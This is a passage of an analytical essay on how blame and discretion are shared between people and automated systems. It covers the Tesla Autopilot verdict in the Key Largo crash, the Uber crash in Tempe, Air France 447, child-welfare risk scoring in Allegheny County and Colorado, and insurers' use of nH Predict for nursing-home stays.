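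Urgency also affects how long drivers take to resume control. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people took between about 2 and 26 seconds when there was no emergency. Drivers also need time to steady their steering once they take the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that this took 35 to 40 seconds after automated driving.

McGee's visual alert came 1.65 seconds before impact, too late to be of much use. An audible alarm might have helped. According to the car's manual, the collision warning monitored up to 525 feet ahead, a distance McGee covered in a little under six seconds. If an alarm had sounded at that distance, an average driver in the pooled studies would have taken about half of that time to respond and could still have stopped on a dry road. This estimate is generous, because collision warnings rarely sound at the limit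 of their range and few of the people in those experiments were pressing the accelerator while reaching for the floor, as McGee was.

### The arguments at trial

The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, conceded that McGee had been negligent but argued that Tesla was also at fault, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored the driver better, and provided automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that its marketing made drivers overconfident.

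The plaintiffs could cite Tesla's own manual, which restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads. Card Sound Road is neither, but the car let McGee use Autosteer there. After an earlier fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, had advised six carmakers to confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked them to find better ways of detecting whether the driver was paying attention, but Tesla did not reply to either recommendation.

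In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) objected that the plaintiffs had not found a single 2019 car with all three safeguards. But General Motors had been selling a system with two of them since 2017. It worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's gaze. Tesla had a stronger argument about the braking. It maintained that tests of the most advanced 2019 cars had found none that would have avoided the crash at McGee's speed.

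Tesla measured attention by the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while looking at the floor. Moore argued that a week's suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla answered that McGee's strikeouts would then have fallen on different days, so nobody could know whether he would have had Autopilot on the evening of the crash. The judge saw no contradiction in Moore's view, because either the threat of losing Autopilot would have made McGee more careful, or he would have carried on as before and probably lost access. She ruled only that the jury could hear this opinion, but the argument is a good one, because McGee used Autopilot for at least 84 per cent of his driving time and clearly hated to be without it.

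The evidence on marketing was more mixed. Tesla had said in a video that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Days before the crash, its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe, though he also expected the car to keep checking for hands on the wheel for at least another six months. There was no evidence that McGee had seen or heard these claims, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. But he had probably watched online videos of people driving Teslas hands-free, and he believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. That is only 7 per cent, but a manufacturer with many thousands of customers should expect some of them to share that belief.

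Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025), the company described him as a distracted driver who had, to his credit, accepted responsibility. McGee told the jury that he was completely responsible for operating the car. He added, according to Insurance Journal, that he had expected Autopilot to help if he made a mistake, and said, "I do feel like it failed me".

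The underlying dispute was over what McGee would have done in a car without Autopilot, or with a stricter version of it. The plaintiffs' experts admitted that he might have dropped his phone and crashed anyway, and other drivers have run that stop sign without any automation. But a driver who has to steer soon notices when looking away makes the car drift, and Autosteer removed that cue. The plaintiffs did not have to prove with certainty what McGee would have done, and no evidence could have proved it.

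### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025, after a three-week trial, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides's parents (Hanson Bridgett, 2025). Tesla had to pay only its share of this, about $43 million. But the jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

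Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She held that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Business groups have supported Tesla on appeal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other associations, objects that the missing safeguards were not customary in 2019. Florida law judges a product by the state of the art when it was made. The associations also warn that a car built to brake for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake unnecessarily and might be hit by another car. They call such large awards an "innovation tax" that would discourage companies from adding safety features at all. Kang's *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M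 Tesla Crash Verdict* (2026) reports that a trade association of manufacturers made a similar argument in August. False braking is a real danger, but it has no bearing on whether to use a camera to monitor the driver or restrict the roads where the system can operate.

In a separate objection to the punitive damages, Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, argues that Florida reserves them for conduct close to manslaughter, and that a company that followed industry standards and kept improving its product cannot meet that threshold. It relies on a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages against Tesla over another Autopilot crash. Tesla argues that, if punitive damages are allowed, state law caps them at three times its share of the compensation, or about $128 million. This cap would not change the jury's division of fault.

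The plaintiffs answered in September 2026 that the jury had enough evidence to find both that the car was defective and that McGee had been misled about it (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers rejected the "tax" argument, arguing that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The appeal was still open in November, when Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict and blamed McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

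### Air France 447 and the moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's moral crumple zone, the person instead absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She developed the idea in her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, using Air France 447 as one of her main cases.

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The airline knew about the problem and was already replacing the probes on other aircraft. Without a reliable speed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, and it hit the Atlantic less than four and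 a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people aboard died.

The crew made fatal errors, but their equipment was hard to understand. The stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers rejected it as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading became valid and the warning started again. The crew had also had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, because the autopilot normally did it. Elish argues that automation had left the pilots less able to take over and that the public then blamed them for taking over badly.

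In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery follows Elish in describing the faulty equipment as largely an afterthought in both public opinion and the official report. This is a little unfair to the French investigators, who also criticised the crew's training and recommended changes to it. But newspapers summarised their findings mostly as pilot error.

### The operator in Tempe

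The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, fits Elish's account more closely than the Key Largo crash does. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety operator, employed to watch the road and intervene when necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the seconds before the crash.

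| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software keeps changing the classification and discards her earlier movements each time |
| 1.2 | The software identifies an imminent collision and begins a one-second delay before acting |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, and an alert sounds as the car prepares to slow |
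| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | Vasquez brakes |

Uber's engineers had added the delay to stop the car from braking hard for false alarms, assuming the operator would deal with real emergencies. They had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while their software was driving. The software could not recognise someone crossing outside a crosswalk as a pedestrian. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

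Vasquez was looking at her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash, and named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. In 2019 a county attorney found no basis for charging Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

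Vasquez failed in her duty to watch. She had no control over the delay, the disabled brakes or the decision to have her work alone for hours, but in the criminal case she had to answer for all of it.

### How people apportion blame in experiments

Joseph Avery, a legal scholar, tested whether ordinary people share the prosecutors' instinct. He asked people eligible for jury service to assign fault after a machine handed control to a person and harm followed. One set of experiments concerned a crash in a semi-autonomous car, and the other concerned a racially biased bail decision made with an algorithm. Participants put most of the fault on the person, even when that person could hardly have been expected to cope. When a human handed control to another human, participants divided the fault equally. They assigned more fault to parties they thought were more capable of moral judgement. Avery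 calls the tendency to blame the person who takes over from a machine "fumble bias", and he found it whether he asked about blame, cause or legal liability.

In a related set of experiments published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants to divide the blame after a car killed a pedestrian. The car had two drivers, one in charge and the other able to intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine had both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. This bias is narrower than the one Avery reported, since it appears only when there is human error. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient on faulty automation and that safety standards might have to come from national law.

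Jurors in a real trial get more information than study participants reading about an invented crash. Avery found that explaining the difficulty of handovers might partly correct the bias, and the Miami jury heard three weeks of evidence that included McGee's strikeouts and Tesla's design choices.

### Whether the jury put McGee in a crumple zone

The jury gave McGee twice as much of the fault as Tesla, which is roughly what the experiments would predict. Elish claims that people receive blame out of proportion to their control, but McGee had a great deal of control. He chose to speed and to look away, and he knew that stopping at the sign was his job, so a two-thirds share is defensible. The verdict limits her account in another way, because the jury also held Tesla at fault and imposed punitive damages on it alone.

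Courts have not settled how to divide fault between driver and manufacturer. Tesla had won two earlier Autopilot trials in California and settled other cases confidentially. In the first trial over a fatal crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that Benavides was the first of these cases with a victim outside the car. Jurors may find it easier to hold a manufacturer responsible when the person seeking compensation did nothing wrong.

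The kind of proceeding also affects who is blamed. In a civil case, injured people have good reason to sue the company, which can pay far more than a driver, and Florida juries may divide fault by percentage. A prosecutor must choose whom to charge, and will find it easier to prove that one person was watching a phone than that a company's many decisions amounted to a crime. Elish's account is therefore more convincing for Tempe than for Key Largo.

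Percentages can be misread as meaning that each party caused a separate portion of the harm. McGee could have prevented all of the harm by looking up, and Tesla might have prevented all of it by suspending his use of Autopilot. The figures of 67 and 33 are the jury's judgement of how badly each behaved.

### What Tesla changed

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, investigated Autopilot over several years. It concluded that the system gave drivers confidence by doing so much of the driving but did too little to keep them attentive. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting the driver was not in control. Tesla responded in December 2023 with a recall of about two million vehicles, carried out through a software update. Drivers who repeatedly ignore the warnings now lose Autopilot for a week, much as Moore proposed. Mary Cummings,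 the plaintiffs' other expert, thought this would probably have prevented the Key Largo crash.

Tesla still did not confine Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. After counting 20 crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA opened a second investigation to determine whether the recall had gone far enough.

Pressing the accelerator still overrides the automation. In a recent Texas case, a Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the pedal all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. After the Überlingen collision, aviation regulators gave the machine's advice priority over the controller's. Carmakers have reason to give the driver priority instead, since a driver may need to accelerate to escape danger or override a false alarm. But pressing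 the pedal is poor evidence that the driver has seen what is ahead, and a car that has detected a stop sign and a parked vehicle could at least sound an alarm while leaving the driver in control of the accelerator.

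## Call screeners and a risk score in Allegheny County's child protection service

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a supervisor considers both a call screener's input and a risk score when deciding whether to send a child protection investigator to a family's home. The two are based on largely different information about the family. The screener hears the caller's current concerns, while a statistical model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates the score from years of government records. Making an unnecessary visit can frighten a family, and failing to make a necessary one can leave a child in danger.

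### One call

Suppose a teacher phones the hotline about a seven-year-old boy who has come to school hungry and in dirty clothes for two weeks. State staff first sort the report by type. If it alleges abuse as state law defines it, the county must investigate and the score is not used. The teacher's call alleges neglect, so the county can choose whether to investigate. The county took more than 10,000 calls of this kind in 2016, and the Associated Press (2017) noted that some of them reflect poverty rather than mistreatment.

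The screener records the allegation, who made it and the children's ages, then looks up everyone in the household in the county's data warehouse. The warehouse holds records of past child protection cases, arrests and contact with other services. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how this worked before August 2016. The county expected screeners to review the records but gave them little guidance on how to weigh them, and could not check whether they had done so. Screeners never learned what became of the families, so they had little chance to improve.

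The tool added one step to call screening. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) write that the screener assesses the call and makes a recommendation, and only then runs the tool. The supervisor receives the report with the score and decides whether to "screen in" the call, which means sending an investigator. The investigator has 60 days to close the matter or offer the family services, and in severe cases a court may order the child's removal.

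The first version of the tool, which the county used until late 2018, contained two models. One estimated the chance of another report about the child within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other estimated the chance of foster care within two years if it did. Their inputs included demographic details, child protection history, criminal records, public mental health and addiction treatment, and use of public assistance. Each model gave each child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest score in the household. A screener handling a call about a hungry boy could therefore see the score of his teenage sister if she had a long history in foster care.

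Most scores only inform the screener's decision. But a foster care score of 18 or more brought up the label "mandatory screen-in", and the call went to an investigator unless a supervisor approved screening it out. The county now calls this default its high-risk protocol. The county told the public throughout that people made the decisions, which was true, but for the highest scores an investigation went ahead unless a person stopped it.

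### Why a screener and a score can differ

The foster care model estimates what will happen to a child over two years, but the screener wants to know whether the child is safe now and whether the allegation, if true, would amount to neglect. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes two examples that a Colorado county with a similar tool used to train its workers. If a report clearly alleges sexual abuse of a child with no history, the child may score low, but state law requires an investigation. Workers should not investigate a new complaint that doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, even if the child has a long history and will probably score high.

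Even a high score leaves a lot of room for disagreement. In Colorado, a score of 15 meant a 14 per cent chance of removal within two years, and a score of 20, the highest possible, meant 48 per cent, so more than half of the children with that score would stay at home. A high risk also does not mean that another visit would help. Investigators had already seen 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children in the year before the new call.

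Screeners also discount records they consider out of date. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a plain-language account by the Cheng study's researchers, describes a worker who searched criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents used drugs. The worker said that a prison term from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The worker's view may be wrong on average, since a model gives weight to an old conviction only if it helped to predict earlier outcomes. But the worker knew what the caller had alleged and could judge which records were relevant to it.

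So an override alone does not show that the screener is ignoring evidence or that the tool has failed. A software fault in Pittsburgh made it possible to check whether screeners depart from the score more often when it is wrong, which is more useful to know.

### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

For more than a year after the tool's launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a history could appear to have none. The tool calculated its score from these faulty inputs. The county disclosed the problem, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score workers had seen with the score the model should have produced. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families with open cases, which left 11,802 referrals made between January 2015 and December 2017.

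De-Arteaga and colleagues first checked whether the tool had changed screeners' decisions, because a wrong score could mislead only screeners who looked at it. Screeners sent investigators to about 45 per cent of cases both before and after the tool was introduced, but they selected cases differently. Among cases whose correct score called for the "mandatory" label, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

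The researchers then looked at errors in the displayed scores. Among cases displayed with a score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. When the correct score called for the mandatory label, workers were about equally likely to investigate the case whatever score the screen showed, even if it was more than 12 points too low. Workers also resisted some false alarms, investigating 66 per cent of all cases that displayed the label but 57 per cent of those that displayed it by mistake.

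These results are good evidence that workers did not blindly follow the score. A third of the cases labelled "mandatory" did not lead to an investigation, although screening them out needed a supervisor's approval. But workers were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Outside the top group, they showed no clear sign of noticing an inflated score, so a family whose 8 appeared as a 13 could not rely on a screener to correct it.

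De-Arteaga and colleagues could not ethically assign wrong scores at random, and most of the errors were small. They also treated the model's corrected score as the right answer. As a partial check, they looked at what investigators did next, though this covered only the families who were investigated. Among investigated referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores and for 15 per cent of the others.

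The steady rate of investigation across displayed scores is also slightly puzzling. If the displayed score had caused the rise from 58 to 71 per cent, the rise should not have appeared in cases that displayed a low score by mistake. Perhaps having to run the tool made screeners read the records more carefully. They could still see the correct histories in the data warehouse and had learned to interpret them before the tool existed.

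Workers hired later lack that experience. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a follow-up on hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had done the job without the scores. The ability to catch a faulty score may therefore fade as experienced staff leave, much as Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills when they seldom take over from a machine.

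### Racial disparity with the tool alone and with workers

Black people make up 13.5 per cent of the county's population, but more than half of its referrals involve a Black child. Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened between 2016 and 2018 if the county had investigated every discretionary referral with a high score (15 or above). They originally reported that the tool alone would have screened in 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap was 9 percentage points when workers made the decisions using the tool.

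The county then told the researchers that it used different data for its own analysis, and sent them a corrected set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran every analysis on the corrected data and published the new figures beside the old ones in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

| Who decides (corrected data) | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
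|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, at 15 or above | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding still held. The racial gap is wider under the tool alone than under workers using it, partly because a cut-off of 15 would mean investigating far more children of both races. But the gap is also wider in relative terms, since the tool alone would have screened in Black children 1.36 times as often as white children, compared with 1.16 times for workers using it.

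In the original data, the tool alone correctly predicted the outcomes it was designed to predict for 51.0 per cent of children, compared with 46.5 per cent for the workers. In the corrected data, the workers were slightly ahead, at 50.4 per cent compared with 48.4 per cent for the tool. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which is more accurate. They had already doubted that the comparison was fair to the workers, who were not trying to predict those outcomes.

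Rittenhouse and colleagues correctly object that the tool-only results are purely theoretical, because nobody designed the tool to run without supervision. But critics fear that a county short of money might one day use it that way, and the simulation is a reasonable answer to them. The simulation does not show whether adding the tool improved on what screeners did before, and in the table above, the workers' gap hardly changed.

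Using records from 2010 to 2020, Rittenhouse and colleagues find a larger improvement. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals from home within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Most of the change came from high-scoring referrals, where investigation is the default. Two of the colleagues, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the tool, which is a reason to want a replication, though the paper is peer-reviewed and uses data from a much longer period.

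The gap can narrow without fewer investigations of Black families. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among cases that warranted the mandatory label, investigations rose for both races and slightly more for white children. The default may have closed part of the gap by sending investigators to high-scoring white families whom screeners used to leave alone. People who think the county was missing endangered white children will welcome this, but those who think it investigates too many families will not.

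### What workers know about the tool

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed the county's workers and watched them handle calls. Workers had little information about how the tool calculated scores, and they formed their understanding of it largely by seeing which families scored high or low. They relied on it less when they knew something about a family that was not in the records, or when they thought it was predicting something other than what they had to decide. Pressures and incentives inside the agency also affected how closely they followed it.

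More explanation might not make screeners better at catching errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a list of the inputs behind each score could have exposed the database fault. It could also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the original records, which they had used to work around the fault.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) provides newer evidence from word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers discussing cases with a score in front of them. The workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the algorithm lacked context and put too much weight on history and certain risk factors. They seldom changed their decision to match the score. The tool's influence was modest, but not because the workers objected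 to algorithms on principle.

The explanation workers gave is often correct, as the Colorado training examples show. But they could give it in every case, including those where the history should have changed their minds. A transcript can show that workers had a reason for setting the score aside, but judging that reason requires knowing what later happened to the child.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

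Grimon and Mills followed children long enough to find out. Between November 2020 and March 2022, a large Colorado county displayed risk scores for randomly chosen households and withheld them for the others. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports, and about 170 workers took part. The score again ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from home within two years, without using the current allegation. High scores triggered no automatic action, and workers could ignore the tool, but they recorded the score in their notes in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could see it.

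Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to measure harm independently of the agency's own decisions. Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 0.03 fewer per child. A combined index of six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. This average effect was about a ninth of the difference between children removed to foster care and other children, as the removed children scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index.

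The statistical evidence is weaker than the headline figure of 21 per cent suggests. If the tool had no effect, an injury result at least this large would arise by chance 6.8 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold. For the index, the probability was 4.6 per cent, but Grimon and Mills had registered only its six components before the trial, not the index itself. They found no significant effect on repeat reports or removals, though the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. The tool's developers also lead the research programme that includes the study. Still, all six components moved in the same direction, and random assignment rules out many of the alternative explanations that complicate the Pittsburgh studies.

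Surprisingly, the score changed which children workers investigated among those with similar scores, but it did not lead them to investigate more families overall or high-scoring children more often. The children they did not investigate later had fewer hospital visits related to harm than those not investigated by workers without the score. Among the children they investigated, the share found with an injury rose by about five percentage points, from a base of 6 per cent.

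Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarized the family's history, which let workers focus on new information. The meeting notes are consistent with this explanation. When the score was available, teams more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Nearly all of the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in the notes. But the trial cannot separate the effect of the score itself from that of a general reminder to consider the family's past.

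They also argue that workers and algorithm did better together than either would alone, which researchers call complementarity. The experiment compared workers who had the score with workers who did not, but the results for the algorithm alone were simulated because the law did not allow the county to decide by score alone. Under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, its simulated results were statistically indistinguishable from those of workers who had the score.

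In a second simulation, among children with a score of 20 whom workers did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers could not see the score, and only 0.1 above when they could. A rule requiring investigation at the top score might have protected many of these children if workers had no tool, but it would add little once they had one. This supports showing workers the score without Pittsburgh's default, at least where a team discusses every case. A Pittsburgh supervisor handling a busy hotline may need a stronger prompt to investigate.

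### Consistency, poverty and surveillance

According to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the county aimed to make screening more accurate and more consistent. Consistency is the easier aim to defend. Without the tool, a family's chance of a visit could depend on which screener took the call and whether that screener had time to search the records. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that racial gaps varied less from one worker to another after the county introduced the tool. The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. An independent Stanford evaluation, summarised by Cheng and colleagues, found that accuracy improved for children screened in and may have fallen slightly for those screened out.

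Critics reply that the tool can be consistently unfair. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist who studied it for her 2018 book *Automating Inequality*, argued that the county has extensive data on poor families because they rely on public services, and much less on parents who pay privately for therapy or addiction treatment. Seeking help can therefore raise a family's score. The county partly addressed this complaint in late 2018, when it stopped using public assistance as an input and began using birth records.

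Past investigations create a similar problem. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* criticises New York City's risk model for counting earlier contact with the agency against parents even if investigators found no abuse or neglect. If an agency watches one neighbourhood more closely, families there accumulate more history, which then becomes a reason to watch them.

Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research that links poverty to maltreatment, some of it suggesting that poverty is a cause. If so, a score that rises with poverty may be tracking a real danger, but that does not settle how the county should respond. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that scoring families draws attention away from the social conditions that bring poor people to the agency. If the hungry boy's mother has run out of money, groceries would help him more than an investigator would,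 but an accurate estimate of his risk does not show which he needs. The screener, and whoever decides what else the county can offer, must make that choice.

### Why overrides are hard to judge

Suppose a supervisor screens out the teacher's call despite a score of 19, and two years later the boy is still at home. The supervisor may have been right, or the boy may have been in danger all along without anyone investigating. Now suppose the supervisor sends an investigator, who finds a squalid flat, and a court removes the boy. The prediction has come true, but partly because the score led to the visit. If the investigator instead arranges help and the boy stays at home, the same score looks like a false alarm. The county never observes what would have happened under the other decision, and researchers who study judges' use of risk scores have the same problem.

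Any measure of accuracy based on removals has this weakness, including those in Cheng et al. and Rittenhouse et al. Hospital records are better because a child can turn up in an emergency room whether or not the agency has visited. However, they miss most neglect and can't show whether a particular override was right. Only a comparison between groups, like the one in Colorado, can show whether overrides help overall.

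Supervisors risk more by overriding a high score than by accepting it. If a child comes to harm after an override, the file will show the score and the name of the supervisor who overrode it, but if an investigator upsets a family for nothing, the file will show that the supervisor followed the protocol. This gives supervisors a motive to let the default stand, although their record during the software fault suggests that many resisted it. The developers who chose the target and the managers who set the threshold at 18 affect far more families, but they are not named on individual decisions.

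### The tool's present status

The county still uses the tool and has advised other jurisdictions on similar ones, according to Allegheny County DHS's current public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. *The Number That Knocks*, from the advocacy newsletter PMC Intelligence Desk (2026), reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination by the tool has been open since 2022 without public findings. It also describes a new $6 million federal programme to pilot predictive tools in child welfare agencies. The newsletter campaigns against such tools, so its account of the inquiry needs confirmation from a more neutral source.

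The county has also changed how it describes the score. An earlier Allegheny County DHS page described it as a prediction of future involvement in child welfare. The current page describes it as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", although Rittenhouse and colleagues describe a model that predicts removal from home. Investigators and a court decide on removal, and some harmed children never come to their attention. The wording matters because a supervisor considering an override will find it much harder to set aside a warning that a child will be hurt than an estimate of what the agency will do.

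## Physician sign-off and a length-of-stay prediction in US insurance

US health insurers also give statistical predictions to staff who decide individual cases. In nursing home care, the staff decide when the insurer will stop paying. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, and about half of its members have chosen a private version called Medicare Advantage. The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed sum each month for each member, however much care that member uses, so the insurer saves money when a patient goes home sooner.

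### Frances Walter's seventeen days

In June 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin who lived alone, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage such stays. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained records of how naviHealth handled hers.

NaviHealth used a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients. The tool produces a six-page report with an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. Walter's expected stay was 16.6 days, and naviHealth cited that figure repeatedly when assessing whether she still qualified for coverage. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited it again and said she had recovered enough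 to fall outside Medicare's criteria. Security Health Plan stopped paying on the seventeenth day.

According to medical notes from that month, Walter rated her pain at the maximum and could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. While she appealed, she spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with little money. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for more than three weeks of care.

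The records do not show how much the estimate influenced the medical director, who might have reached the same opinion without it. But the clinical evidence for that opinion was weak, and payment stopped almost exactly when the tool had predicted the patient would leave.

Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents older patients without charge, described a similar match in *Testimony for the Health, Education, Labor & Pensions Subcommittee* (2023). Her client Jim, who was 81, had gone into a nursing home after pneumonia. His doctors and therapists recommended 30 days of therapy, but nH Predict's estimate was 14.2 to 17.8 days. The denial came on day 16, and coverage ended two days later, although Jim's records included the words "Currently not safe to return home with wife". He left on day 25 because he feared the bills, and his family won on the second appeal. Huberty chose Jim's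 case to illustrate a problem, so it isn't evidence of how often reviewers miss such notes.

### How a 1 per cent target limits discretion

At NaviHealth, case managers, some of them licensed therapists, gathered the records, ran nH Predict and decided whether to ask for more time or recommend a denial. A physician reviewer then made the final decision.

UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. Internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman show that case managers' target for 2022 was to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days, which the company tightened to less than 1 per cent for 2023. Both targets came too late to explain Walter's denial, but they show how a company can remove most of the discretion from a job without changing the job description.

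The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If nH Predict predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total 101 days. One case manager whom the reporters observed at work had 27 patients. If the tool had predicted 17 days for each, the target would have allowed less than five extra days across the whole group. An appeal typically added several days to a stay, so a single appeal could use up the group's allowance.

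A group target lets one patient's short stay make up for another's long one, but with a list of this size, chance alone would make the limit hard to meet. Suppose nH Predict is right on average and the days patients need vary around its predictions with an assumed standard deviation of six days. The total for 27 patients would then have a standard deviation of about 31 days (six times the square root of 27), and a case manager who gave every patient exactly the right amount of care would exceed the limit more than 40 per cent of the time. Chance would matter less over several hundred patients, but if the predictions were even 2 per cent too short, a conscientious case manager would still usually miss the target.

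The 2023 target also counted "short stays", in which patients chose to recover at home or soon returned to hospital. Counting them gave case managers some leeway, but part of that leeway came from patients whose recovery had gone wrong.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. She and other former case managers said the company refused most requests for longer stays. Lynch's supervisor told her that too many of her patients were filing appeals. A training document suggested that case managers respond to nurses who argued that a patient was unsafe to leave by asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" A nurse who had examined the patient could probably have explained why, but case managers had little reason to seek an explanation.

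The pressure on case managers can also affect the decision of the physician, who relies on a file and a recommendation from someone who may lose their job for requesting too many days. Even when case managers asked for more time, physicians could refuse without reading their reasons. In 2021, staff complained that naviHealth was ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor conceded that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A physician who signs on this basis has full legal authority, but the decision is close to what Wagner calls quasi-automation. These accounts come from internal messages and a small number of employees, and naviHealth replied that it trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

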